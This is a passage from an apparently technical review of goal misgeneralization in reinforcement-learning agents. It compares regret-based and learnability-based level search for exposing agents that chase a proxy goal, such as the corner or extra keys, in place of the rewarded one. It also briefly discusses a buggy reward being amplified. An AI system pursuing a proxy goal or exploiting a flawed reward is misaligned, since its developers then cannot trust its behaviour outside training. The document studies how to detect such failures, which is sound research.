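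A distinguishing level does not expose every agent with the proxy goal. Suppose the cheese lies on the way to the corner. Touching it ends the episode, so a mouse that pursued the corner perfectly would walk around it. But a trained mouse that heads for the corner and ignores cheese would run into it and collect the reward. This is why the paper's full name for these levels is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing".

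The danger arises when the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment. Goal misgeneralization is most likely when α is close to 0, and it matters most when β is close to 1.

### A small average loss and a large worst case

Suppose that 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing, and that heading for the corner costs 0.9 in each of them. A corner mouse that navigates perfectly loses, on average,

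0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009

The corner mouse passes if training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, but it loses 0.9 if every maze in deployment is distinguishing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this for returns between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest shortfall in average return allowed in training. If α is no larger than ε, some policy stays within that limit in training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and loses more than βC there.

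The proof builds the policy level by level. In non-distinguishing levels, the policy follows any policy that is optimal for the proxy, which by definition loses nothing. In distinguishing levels, it follows one that loses more than C. Its loss in any level is at most 1, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

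The theorem shows that such a policy could meet the training objective. It doesn't show that training will find one, because it doesn't account for which policies a network learns most easily.

An adversary that chooses the levels can select a distinguishing maze every time, which raises the corner mouse's average regret from 0.009 to 0.9. The corner mouse therefore no longer passes when the tolerance on the largest regret is 0.01.

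If the agent observes the whole level, a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the lowest possible value has an average regret of at most ε in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This is because a single policy can then take the best route in every maze, so the lowest possible value of the largest regret is 0. The trained policy's largest regret is therefore at most ε, and its average regret over any mix of levels can't exceed its largest regret. The guarantee is weaker if the agent sees only part of the maze.

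Conversely, if a policy is within ε of the best return for every possible mix of levels, its largest regret is within ε of the minimum. A developer who wants protection against every possible shift therefore needs a policy whose largest regret is near the minimum, although other training methods might also happen to find one.

A real adversary may miss the worst levels. If the regret on its chosen mix of levels is always within η of the highest regret, the bound on the loss becomes ε + η. In the example, an adversary that never finds the distinguishing mazes can fall short of the highest regret by 0.9. The bound then rises to 0.91 and no longer rules out the corner mouse.

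The proof for minimax regret doesn't use the proxy goal. It rules out both a mouse that navigates badly and a mouse that goes to the corner instead of the cheese, because each has high regret in some maze. The guarantee therefore covers both kinds of failure, but we can't use it to tell which kind the adversary has found.

### The set-up

Both mazes have 13 by 13 squares inside a border, and each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent observes the whole maze as a 15 by 15 grid with separate layers for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. An episode lasts at most 128 steps. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.999, so cheese 30 steps away is still worth about 0.97. Nearly all regret therefore comes from missing the cheese rather than taking a slow route.

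In the dish maze, the researchers marked the dish in six layers of the observation and the cheese in only one. This made the dish easier to learn from, so the agent was more likely to learn the proxy goal.

The training levels came from a mix of two generators, one for non-distinguishing levels and one that produces mostly distinguishing levels. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with shares of 0 and 1 for comparison. Agents trained for 200 million steps with domain randomization, robust PLR or ACCEL. In the main experiments, ACCEL could edit the walls and the mouse's starting position but not the position of the cheese or the dish.

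Both search methods used two regret estimates, one sampled and one exact. The sampled estimate is the agent's highest return so far minus its average return in its latest attempts. Maximum Monte Carlo is similar, but subtracts the critic's prediction instead of that average. The exact estimate replaces the highest return so far with the best possible return, which the program calculates from the shortest path to the cheese. Few environments allow that calculation, so the exact estimate serves to show what a better estimate could achieve. It also avoids the weakness of PLR's usual scores, which can miss a maze where the corner mouse has never touched the cheese.

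The researchers tested every trained agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. In about 7% of that generator's corner mazes, the mouse can't reach the cheese, so even a perfect agent would average less than 1.

### What the agents learned

In the corner maze, domain randomization produced corner-seeking agents until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. Robust PLR and ACCEL both produced cheese-seeking agents in the corner maze at 1%, whichever regret estimate they used, and some of these combinations also worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well at every positive share tested, even 0.001%.

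The search worked as the theory predicts. In both cheese mazes, the adversary played distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the training mix. It played them less often as they became rarer in the mix, and once they were rare enough, most methods no longer corrected the agent. Robust PLR with sampled regret was the first to fail.

At the lowest share, ACCEL drew very few distinguishing mazes. Each round of learning used 32,768 steps, so 200 million steps make about 6,100 rounds, and ACCEL drew a batch of new mazes about once per round. If each batch held 256 mazes, one for each parallel copy of the environment, ACCEL drew about 1.6 million mazes, of which about 16 were distinguishing. Domain randomization drew about as many distinguishing mazes, but ACCEL could keep them and make copies with different walls.

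In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, but they didn't test any percentage between 0 and 2. The corner maze needed about five times that percentage, so there is no general safe percentage.

The threshold also depends on how the agent sees the maze. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in one layer instead of six, domain randomization was fairly robust even at small shares. Adding layers made domain randomization considerably worse but hardly affected the regret methods. As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison in the dish maze therefore partly reflects their choice to use six layers to bring out the failure.

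They also trained agents on mazes where the cheese was either in the corner or within a square region around it, then tested them with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did badly for every region size. The regret methods again trained agents on the distinguishing levels more often, and in some cases this was enough to teach the agent to find cheese in places where none had appeared during training.

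#### Blind spots

To see where an agent still failed, the researchers took one layout of the corner maze, kept the walls and the mouse's starting position fixed, and put the cheese on each of 122 free squares in turn. They coloured each square by the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

Agents found the cheese on more of the squares when trained with better search methods or more distinguishing levels. But some agents trained by regret search still had blind spots, positions where they missed the cheese. A few such positions may barely change an average over 256 random mazes. These maps cover only one layout and the first of eight training runs for each method, so they show that blind spots exist but provide little evidence of how common they are.

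The search had not removed these faults, and researchers had to design a probe to reveal them. The probe was easy to design because they already knew to vary the cheese's position.

#### Longer training

The regret methods had the advantage of more simulation time than domain randomization. Both learned from the same number of steps, but the regret methods also played extra levels just to score them, so a run took about 80 minutes instead of 40. Domain randomization might have caught up with more training.

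Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked this in the dish maze, where domain randomization had done best. They extended domain randomization's training to 1,500 million steps, with three training runs per setting. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped going for the dish. At lower shares, extra training helped less and less, and even 1,500 million steps did not match what most regret methods had achieved in 200 million. The extra steps more than made up for the difference in simulation time. They did not repeat the test in the corner maze.

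The result fits the theorem about average return. Longer training reduces the shortfall ε, so the proxy goal can persist only if its effects are rarer.

### Why training stops at the corner

The theorem allows a corner mouse but does not explain why training would produce one instead of another policy with the same average return. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on simplicity. It uses a version of the corner maze without inner walls. In one setting, the cheese was in a random place in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest.

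The agent went through three stages during training. It first moved up or left at random. It then headed for the top-left corner, taking the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there. Finally, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Each stage lasted a long time and ended quite suddenly. Stopping training during the middle stage would have produced an agent that sought the corner, even though the cheese was usually somewhere else.

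Elliott and colleagues estimated the complexity of the policy at each stage with a measure called the local learning coefficient. Across 25 agents, the estimates averaged 28, 126 and 329, so each better policy was also more complex. In their theory, an idealized learner prefers a simpler policy with higher regret as long as

complexity saved > (n / log n) × extra regret

where n is the number of attempts the learner has seen. As n grows, the right-hand side grows too, and eventually the learner switches to the better policy.

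This suggests that if the adversary raises the corner mouse's extra regret from 0.009 to 0.9, the switch should come when n / log n is only a hundredth as large, other things being equal. Elliott and colleagues did not test an adversary, and they say the link between their idealized learner and ordinary training is still an open problem. In some settings where the agent discounted later rewards less, training skipped the middle stage.

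### Letting the editor move the cheese

ACCEL's editor had no way to move the cheese in the main experiments, so it could multiply distinguishing mazes but never create one from a maze with the cheese in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this editor with three others. Each made 12 edits to a stored level. The table describes them for the corner maze, where α is again the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix:

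| Editor | What it does with the cheese | Can it create a distinguishing level when α = 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Leaves it where it is | No |
| Constant | Puts it in a random place with probability α, otherwise in the corner | No |
| Binomial | Leaves it alone about 35% of the time, otherwise acts like the constant editor | No |
| Unrestricted | Always puts it in a random place | Yes |

With the unrestricted editor, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and corrected the agent even when the training mix contained none. This worked with both regret estimates. The other editors had no distinguishing levels to start from in that case, so their agents kept the proxy goal.

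When the training mix contained a few distinguishing levels, the identity editor did better than the binomial editor, which did better than the constant editor. The identity editor can't move the cheese, so every copy of a distinguishing maze keeps the cheese where it was. The constant editor can move it, but with α at 1%, it puts the cheese back in the corner in 99% of copies, so a distinguishing maze rarely has distinguishing descendants.

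The unrestricted editor's success is weaker evidence for regret search than it appears. Nearly every edited maze had the cheese away from the corner, so the agent would have seen many such mazes even if the program had chosen at random which edited mazes to keep. Domain randomization also worked when all the training levels came from the distinguishing generator. The unrestricted editor succeeded because it could move the cheese, and people let it do so because they knew that the cheese's position mattered.

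A harder test would let the editor change many features, most of them harmless, and check whether changes to the feature that misled the agent get higher regret scores. The comparison of editors doesn't include such a test.

### An adversary that only wants low returns

An adversary that minimizes return tends to pick impossible mazes, even though a corner mouse also gets a low return in distinguishing mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured this tendency by replacing the regret estimate in robust PLR and ACCEL with the negative of the agent's return.

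For most training mixes in the corner maze, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the levels from the corner generator. Unsolvable mazes are common there partly because a corner square has only two neighbours, and both are walls with a probability of 0.25², or about 6%. Even when most training mazes had the cheese outside the corner, around half of the buffer was unsolvable.

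The resulting agents did badly everywhere, including in ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. The researchers think the agents rarely received any reward and so had nothing to learn from.

They also prove that this objective permits goal misgeneralization in principle. If the level space includes an unsolvable maze, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so the objective ranks the corner mouse as highly as any other policy. Unsolvable mazes don't help a tester either, because failing one shows neither a wrong goal nor a lack of skill.

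### Equal regret, different faults

Regret gets rid of the unsolvable mazes, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of failure among the rest. Take two corner mazes in which the cheese is 40 steps away. In one, the cheese is in the corner at the end of a winding route, and the mouse gets lost. In the other, the cheese is at the bottom right, and the mouse walks 20 steps to the empty corner and stays there:

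| What happened | Best return | Mouse's return | Regret | Return on the proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse got lost on the way to the corner | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| The mouse went to the empty corner | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

A program that ranks levels by regret gives both mazes the same score, even if it calculates regret exactly. The mazes differ only in the last column, which can't be calculated without knowing the proxy goal.

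Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this kind of check to show that their agents had the wrong goal. They first confirmed that the agents could navigate, because they got high returns in non-distinguishing mazes. They then ran the agents in distinguishing mazes and scored them as if the reward were for the proxy goal of reaching the corner or the dish, which the agents were never rewarded for in training. Where the return for cheese was low, the return for the proxy goal was high, and the two moved in opposite directions as the training mix changed.

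On average, this is good evidence that the agents were pursuing the proxy. The evidence is especially clear in the dish maze, because a run can end at the cheese, the dish or neither. A run that ends at neither, when the mouse could reach both, suggests the mouse got lost.

But the researchers reported averages over many mazes and did not label individual failures. They counted distinguishing mazes in the corner-maze buffer by checking whether the cheese was away from the corner. That count also depends on knowing the proxy, and it doesn't show why a mouse failed, since a mouse can also get lost in a distinguishing maze.

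The check works less well if the guess about the proxy is slightly wrong. Suppose a mouse has learned to go up and left until walls stop it, rather than to seek the corner. In a maze with many walls, it often stops before reaching the corner and gets neither the cheese nor the proxy reward, so it looks lost. An agent may also have more than one goal. Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that their choice among them was often inexplicable. A check for one known proxy would explain only some of such an agent's failures.

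Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization and the formal definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) both require the agent to keep its capabilities in the new setting. Regret measures neither the agent's capabilities nor its goal. Regret is also ambiguous outside mazes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that, for a team of agents playing simulated football, a regret estimate of 1 can arise in two situations, one of which is that the team concedes a goal.

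*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) raises a related objection to regret, the performance measure that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use. Regret compares an agent with the best possible policy, so it can't distinguish an agent that does harm from one that is merely less useful than it could be. Marklund and colleagues propose comparing the agent's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. Performance below that baseline counts as harm, and the further below it is, the more serious the harm.

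The cheese mazes can't show this difference, because the lowest possible return is 0, which is also the return with no mouse. The difference would show in Shah and colleagues' world of coloured spheres, where the agent that followed the wrong partner did worse than one that did nothing. Even there, Marklund and colleagues' baseline wouldn't identify the agent's goal, because a clumsy agent can also do harm.

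In the cheese mazes, the search did expose the wrong goal, and the choice of task probably helped. The agents saw the whole maze, and with every method except the return-minimizing one, they learned to navigate well when the cheese was in its usual corner. Few solvable mazes with the cheese there would then have had high regret, which left the mazes that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one near the top of the ranking. In the PAIRED mazes, agents see only a small patch and often get lost, so mazes where they fail to navigate could easily fill the buffer instead.

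### What the method takes for granted

The method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues does not require anyone to know the proxy goal before training. They knew it in their experiments, but needed it only to build and check the test. The method does rely on two other assumptions, which they state.

One assumption is that the training system can produce distinguishing levels. In support, the paper points to simulators and to models that generate whole environments, which can already cover a wide range of situations. But that range may still miss the feature that matters. If no level available before deployment is distinguishing, the paper suggests looking at other methods, such as an agent that asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

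They also expect more capable AI systems to make more capable adversaries, which could find or build rare levels that today's methods miss. This is plausible where the adversary's skill limits the search. A more capable adversary would not help with the original CoinRun, which has no distinguishing levels to find.

The other assumption is that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. If two goals earn the same reward in every level, no level distinguishes them. A reward can also be wrong in unusual levels, because the designer probably wrote it with ordinary ones in mind. A regret search amplifies rare rewards, including wrong ones. Suppose that, in one maze out of a thousand, a bug rewards the mouse for touching a yellow tile instead of the cheese. With domain randomization, the bug would hardly affect training. With a regret search, the maze would have high regret because the mouse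 gets nothing for the cheese although a reward is available, so the search would replay the maze until the mouse learned to go for the tile.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and train agents to behave safely despite that uncertainty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes one such method as future work, for cases where the designer has only an imperfect reward and doesn't know how closely it tracks the true one. The agent would minimize its largest regret over the possible correlations between the two rewards, and prioritized level replay could be adapted to sample these correlations instead of mazes.

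## Keys and chests: when the regret estimate misleads the search

In the cheese mazes, a search for high regret usually found the levels that exposed the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the same comparison in a harder game called Keys and Chests, where one version of the search did worse than random sampling. The training mix contained levels that exposed the wrong goal, and the reward in them was correct. But the search passed them over because their regret estimate was low.

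### Ten keys for three chests

A mouse moves through a maze of 13 by 13 squares that contains keys and chests. It picks up a key by stepping on it, which earns no reward. If it steps on a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the mouse earns a reward of 1. The episode ends after 128 steps, or earlier if the mouse has opened as many chests as the level allows.

Ordinary training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests. The mouse needs every key it can find, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that wants them only for opening chests. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. Seven of the keys are useless there, and a mouse that goes after them can run out of time with chests still closed. Running out of time reduces the reward far more than being slow does, because a chest the mouse opens on the last step is still worth 0.88.

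The wrong goal is harder to identify here than in the cheese mazes, because even a perfect mouse sometimes detours for a second key on its way to a chest, depending on the layout. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore measured how many keys the mouse carried on average, since more than three are no use in a level with three chests. Agents that earned little reward in the distinguishing levels tended to carry more keys. All the agents trained on ordinary levels did well in those levels, so they were not simply clumsy. This is fairly good evidence of a wrong goal, although a mouse that wanders aimlessly among ten keys will also pick some up by accident.

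Domain randomization produced agents that hoarded keys until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing, the same threshold as in the corner maze. ACCEL with exact regret did well at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. ACCEL with the sampled regret estimate did worse than domain randomization, and its adversary played distinguishing levels no more often than they occurred in the training mix.

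### Why the estimate stayed low

The sampled estimate uses the agent's highest return so far in place of the best possible return, so it can be high only if the agent has done well in that level at least once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the agent rarely does well by chance in the distinguishing levels, because chests are much scarcer there.

Two levels with invented numbers show the effect:

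| Level | Best possible return | Best return so far | Latest average | Exact regret | Sampled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

Exact regret is three times as high in the second level, but the sampled estimate is three times as high in the first. A program that ranks levels by the sampled estimate therefore keeps the first level, which is ordinary, and drops the second, which exposes the hoarder.

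The poor estimate seems to have hurt ACCEL more than robust PLR. ACCEL makes edited copies of the levels it replays, so if the wrong levels score highly, it makes more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the flexibility that helped ACCEL in the cheese mazes became a disadvantage here. They also tried an editor that sometimes changed the numbers of keys and chests, but ACCEL did just as badly with it when using the sampled estimate.

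Replacing the sampled estimate with exact regret, and changing nothing else, fixed the problem, so the estimate was almost certainly the cause. But exact regret takes a lot of computation even in this small game. For each level, the program had to compare 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. With ten keys and ten chests, it would have to compare about 2 × 10¹⁷.

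### A level that the agent solves 2% of the time

The problem is not peculiar to keys and chests. As an illustration, take a solvable maze in which success earns 1 and failure earns 0. An agent with the wrong goal stumbles on the true goal in 2% of its attempts, so its regret is close to the maximum:

regret = 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

Now suppose the program scores the maze after four attempts. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

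1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078

In the other 92% of cases, the program records four failures. The sampled estimate is then 0 − 0 = 0, the same as for a maze whose goal is behind a solid wall. The agent would need 35 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Learnability, p(1 − p), does not help much either. It is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, when the highest possible value is 0.25. A maze that the agent has half mastered looks far more attractive by both measures, although its regret is only about half as large:

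| Maze | Success rate | Regret | Chance of a success in four attempts | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes the wrong goal | 2% | 0.98 | 8% | 0.0196 |
| Half mastered | 50% | 0.50 | 94% | 0.25 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

One lucky success would raise the sampled estimate to about 0.98 for as long as the program kept the maze. But a maze that scores 0 at first usually doesn't enter the buffer, so the agent gets no more attempts at it.

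PAIRED's second agent could solve the problem if it had learned the true goal. It would succeed every time, and the estimate would be 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. But the antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist, so it may well pick up the same habit. If it also succeeds 2% of the time, the average estimate over many rounds of four attempts each is:

0.078 − 0.02 = 0.058

In the half-mastered maze, two equally skilled agents would give an average estimate of 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44. The adversary would therefore receive more than seven times as much reward for building that maze. Because PAIRED compares two agents, it can't detect a fault they share.

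### What the common scores measure

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked whether the usual scores pick out useful levels. Most of their analysis used JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot uses laser distance readings to drive around obstacles to a goal. They took the best agent trained with PLR and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. They calculated positive value loss, maximum Monte Carlo and learnability for each level.

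Maximum Monte Carlo had no correlation with learnability and a slight positive correlation with the success rate. When every solvable level gives a reward of 1 or 0, a higher success rate means lower regret, so the score tended to be slightly higher where regret was lower. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered often scored as high as useful ones.

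The levels that each method stored tell the same story. These are averages over the course of training:

| Method and score | Success rate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Sampling for Learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

ACCEL's buffers should hold the levels with the highest regret, but the agents succeeded on those levels at least 94% of the time, so someone looking there for failures would find mostly successes.

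Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic's errors make the regret estimate misleading. The robot sees only its surroundings, which makes future reward hard to predict. If an agent always solves a level but the critic predicts a return of 0.7, maximum Monte Carlo gives the level a score of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, although regret is 0. The mastered level then ranks above solvable levels that the agent has never solved, which typically score 0 or less.

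### Choosing levels by learnability

The last row of the table shows Sampling for Learnability (SFL), the method that Rutherford and colleagues proposed instead. In JaxNav, SFL draws 5,000 random levels, measures the agent's success rate in each and keeps the 100 with the highest learnability. The agent trains on these for 50 updates, and then SFL draws a new set. Measuring the success rates adds little time because the program can run thousands of levels in parallel and does not train on them. In ordinary mazes, a full training run took about 29 minutes with either SFL or PLR.

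In p(1 − p), p measures how often the agent gets a success to learn from, and 1 − p measures how much room it has to improve. SFL beat PLR, ACCEL and domain randomization on the levels where each method's agents did worst. In single-agent JaxNav, the methods performed about equally on average across all levels, so SFL's benefit was mainly in the rare bad cases.

Exact regret did about as well as learnability in JaxNav. Rutherford and colleagues tested it by scoring levels with 1 − p and drawing only solvable ones. Without that restriction, the same score did badly because it favored impossible levels. This suggests that regret is a good target but the usual estimates of it are poor.

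Someone looking for wrong goals would get very different results from the two scores. The maze that the agent solves 2% of the time would rank near the top by regret and near the bottom by learnability. Rutherford and colleagues also tried a compromise that scores a level higher the more rarely the agent solves it, but gives 0 to levels the agent never solves. It performed about as well as learnability in JaxNav but poorly in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with changing rules and goals. It would rank the 2% maze much higher than learnability does, as long as the program had recorded at least one success there.

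Learnability could still plausibly correct a wrong goal. A corner mouse sometimes runs into cheese that lies close to its usual route. If this happens in half its attempts, learnability is at its maximum, and training rewards the mouse for leaving its route to get the cheese. Once the mouse does so reliably, levels with cheese a little farther away may become the half-solved ones, and the mouse could gradually learn to go for the cheese wherever it is. This requires some levels with middling success rates at the start. If the mouse takes nearly the same path every time, it reaches the cheese in any given level almost always or almost never, and learnability is low in both cases.

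In their 2025 paper on the cheese maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote that researchers had not yet studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization. They thought learnability might help to the extent that it leads agents to train on distinguishing levels. Rutherford and colleagues' experiments don't settle this, because they measured success rates and had no proxy goal.

### Scoring levels that are not simply won or lost

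Learnability in its original form needs a clear success or failure, and Keys and Chests has neither. A mouse can open one, two or three chests. Monette and colleagues extended the score to such cases by using the fact that p(1 − p) is the variance of a return that is either 1 or 0. Their version starts from the standard deviation of the agent's returns in a level:

score = standard deviation of returns × bell curve around the buffer's average return

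They added the bell curve because, in several environments, returns also varied a lot in levels where the agent did very badly. The curve lowers the scores of levels whose average return is far from the buffer's average.

Both parts of the score could make a search miss wrong goals. If a key hoarder opens exactly one of three chests at about the same time in every attempt, its returns don't vary and the score is 0, although its regret is nearly 2. If its returns do vary but their average is two standard deviations below the buffer's average, the bell curve cuts the score by about 86%. This penalizes levels where a capable agent does unusually badly, which someone looking for a wrong goal would want to see.

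In experiments by Monette and colleagues, the score that worked best depended on the environment. In ordinary mazes, where they could calculate regret exactly, their method with exact regret clearly beat every other method on the solvable levels where agents did worst. In XLand-Minigrid, their method improved on earlier ones only when it used learnability.

Their convergence proof covers regret but not learnability, because it relies on the adversary gaining what the agent loses. That is true of regret, but when an agent's success rate improves from 10% to 50%, learnability rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so both the agent and the adversary gain.

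### Better estimates of regret

Other researchers have kept regret as the target and tried to estimate it better. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, start from the observation that positive value loss captures only errors in the critic's predictions. An agent can also lose reward because it misjudges where its actions will lead. They therefore train a second network to predict what happens after each move, and add its average error to the score:

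regret estimate = positive value loss + α × average prediction error

Here α sets the weight of the second term. Another measure, called co-learnability, is how much the estimated regret of the replayed levels falls after the agent trains on a given level. A level gets high priority if it is difficult and training on it seems to help with others. This measure is rough because the agent trains on many levels at once, so the improvement can't be traced to a particular one.

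Cho and colleagues built TRACED on ACCEL and tested both on 12 mazes that the agents had not trained on. After 10,000 updates, TRACED's average success rate was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and it used 6% more computing time. TRACED after 10,000 updates also did better than ACCEL after 20,000, in about half the time.

Prediction error measures how poorly a network predicts the environment, not which goal the agent pursues. The network may accurately predict what happens when a key-hoarding agent walks past a chest to get another key. TRACED could still rank distinguishing levels higher because they are rare and the network has had less training on them. That would help the search, but TRACED would also favor other unusual levels, including harmless ones.

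Mead and colleagues tackled the estimate from a different side in 2026. They argue that positive value loss looks for the wrong thing, since it rises when an attempt goes better than expected, while a challenging level usually goes worse. Their score, maximised negative advantage, compares the agent's best prospects during an attempt with what came of them. For a single look-ahead, it is:

regret estimate = best prospect along the way − what the agent ended up with

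A prospect is the reward so far plus the critic's prediction of the reward still to come. If the critic is right, and the same action always has the same effect, some policy could achieve at least the best prospect. The best prospect minus the agent's average return therefore can't exceed the true regret. The score subtracts the return from a single attempt instead of the average, to depend less on the critic. An unlucky attempt can therefore push the score above the true regret. The full score averages over look-aheads of different lengths and over all the steps of the attempt.

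Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 at the start of a maze and 0.9 as the corner mouse approaches the corner, but the corner is empty and the mouse gets nothing. Without discounting, the estimate from the first step to the end is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. Positive value loss, calculated over the whole attempt, is 0 because nothing went better than predicted.

The score is high here because the critic makes the same mistake as the mouse and predicts a reward in the corner. This mistake is realistic, since the critic in CoinRun also predicted reward at the wall even without a coin. Maximised negative advantage might therefore be fairly good at finding wrong goals when the critic's predictions contain the same error. But the score is 0 in any level the agent has never solved, so in the 2% maze it would still be 0 after four attempts in 92% of cases.

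In tests by Mead and colleagues, the new score improved both PLR and ACCEL, most of all in mazes where the agent must fetch a key to unlock a door. PLR did extremely badly there with either of the older scores, but with the new one it was the best of the methods that replay or sample random levels. SFL also did badly. Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability may be too crude for such mazes because it depends only on how an attempt ends. These tests measured whether agents could learn a difficult skill, and the mazes had no built-in proxy goal.

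### Levels that the agent has never solved

Any score based on the agent's own successes needs a rule for levels where the agent has never succeeded. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) describes this difficulty for controllers that must keep a system out of danger, such as one that must stop a car from hitting the car in front. The weather and the starting speed vary, and in some combinations no controller could prevent a crash.

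If the simulation has no randomness and the controller stays safe on a level once, that level is certainly feasible. Repeated crashes don't prove that a level is impossible, because the controller may just be poor. Learnability is 0 for any level where the agent always fails, so a search guided by it skips both impossible levels and feasible ones that are still too hard for the agent.

In work by So and colleagues, a classifier instead learns to estimate which combinations are feasible, with past successes treated as reliable evidence and failures as weak evidence. They then train the controller partly on combinations it has not yet handled safely and partly on ones it used to handle but now fails. In simulated control tasks, their controllers covered over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than controllers from the best existing method.

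This would give the corner mouse more chances. A maze where it has never touched the cheese could stay in training, and the mouse might eventually succeed there by accident. But some training also goes to impossible mazes. The approach, which So and colleagues designed to improve safety skills rather than correct a wrong goal, also doesn't show a tester why the mouse keeps failing.

### Regret that no agent can remove

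A perfect estimate of regret can also mislead the search if the agent can't tell which level it is in. In the T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues, nothing shows which way the goal lies, so the agent has to guess. Guessing leaves a regret of 1 that no training can remove, and the search stagnates on these mazes.

Learnability has the same weakness here. An agent that turns left or right at random succeeds half the time, so learnability is 0.25, its highest possible value, although the agent has nothing left to learn.

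Such mazes also weaken the guarantee against goal misgeneralization. When the agent can see the whole level, a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum loses at most ε on average in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that with hidden levels the limit becomes:

loss ≤ ε + g

The gap g is the smallest achievable worst-case regret over all levels, minus the smallest achievable average regret in deployment. Suppose the level space contains T-mazes and fully visible cheese mazes, but the agent meets only cheese mazes in deployment. The first number is 1 because of the T-mazes, and the second is 0 because a good mouse can solve every visible maze, so g is 1. With ε at 0.01, the limit is 1.01. A corner mouse that loses 0.9 in every deployment maze is within that limit.

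Beukman and colleagues remedy this by applying the minimax regret rule in stages. The agent first gets its regret in the T-mazes as low as possible. The method then keeps the agent's behaviour in those mazes fixed and searches for the highest regret among levels the agent can tell apart from T-mazes. A mouse in a cheese maze can see that it is not in a T-maze, so it can still change its behaviour in the cheese maze, and its regret of 0.9 there becomes the next target. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to this kind of refinement as a way to address the gap.

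Hidden chance factors cause a different problem, because the search can change how often each outcome occurs. In Jiang's blind choice between an apple and a banana, suppose the banana is correct 70% of the time in the intended environment and a correct choice earns 1. An agent that always picks the banana averages 0.7 there. But its regret is 1 whenever the apple is correct, so an adversary would show it those levels more often. The policy with the smallest maximum regret picks each fruit half the time and averages 0.5 in the intended environment.

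SAMPLR, Jiang's method, still lets the search choose the levels. But it trains the agent as if the correct fruit had come up at its natural rate, given what the agent has seen so far in the episode, so the agent learns to take the banana. In a cheese maze, the same correction would not change the search's emphasis on rare levels, because the mouse can see where the cheese is and there is nothing hidden to resample.

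Without the correction, a tester might see an agent pick the apple too often and conclude that it had learned to seek apples. The tester can check this simply by showing the agent which fruit is correct, if it has learned to use such a signal. An agent that then chooses correctly was only guessing badly before, while one that keeps taking the apple may have the wrong goal.

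## Searching for failures of a finished agent

In the methods described so far, the search and the agent change together. A probe comes later, when the agent has stopped learning, so scores no longer go out of date and the program can repeat a level any number of times. For example, the mouse that reaches the cheese in 2% of its attempts could attempt the same maze a thousand times. It would succeed about 20 times, and its high regret there would be easy to see.

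A search against a fixed agent can also keep returning to the first failure it finds, because the agent never learns from it. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) gives an extreme example. In its game, an attacker creates enemy units and chooses their lane, speed, health and weapons, while four defenders try to survive. After 500 episodes in which both sides learned, the attacker threatened both sides of the board at once in 94.0% of episodes and put a tough unit in front of a dangerous one as a shield in 98.2%. When the attacker trained against defenders that moved at random and never learned, the figures were 13.7% and 21.2%. This attacker won in 14 steps on average with simple units, so it had little to gain from learning anything else.

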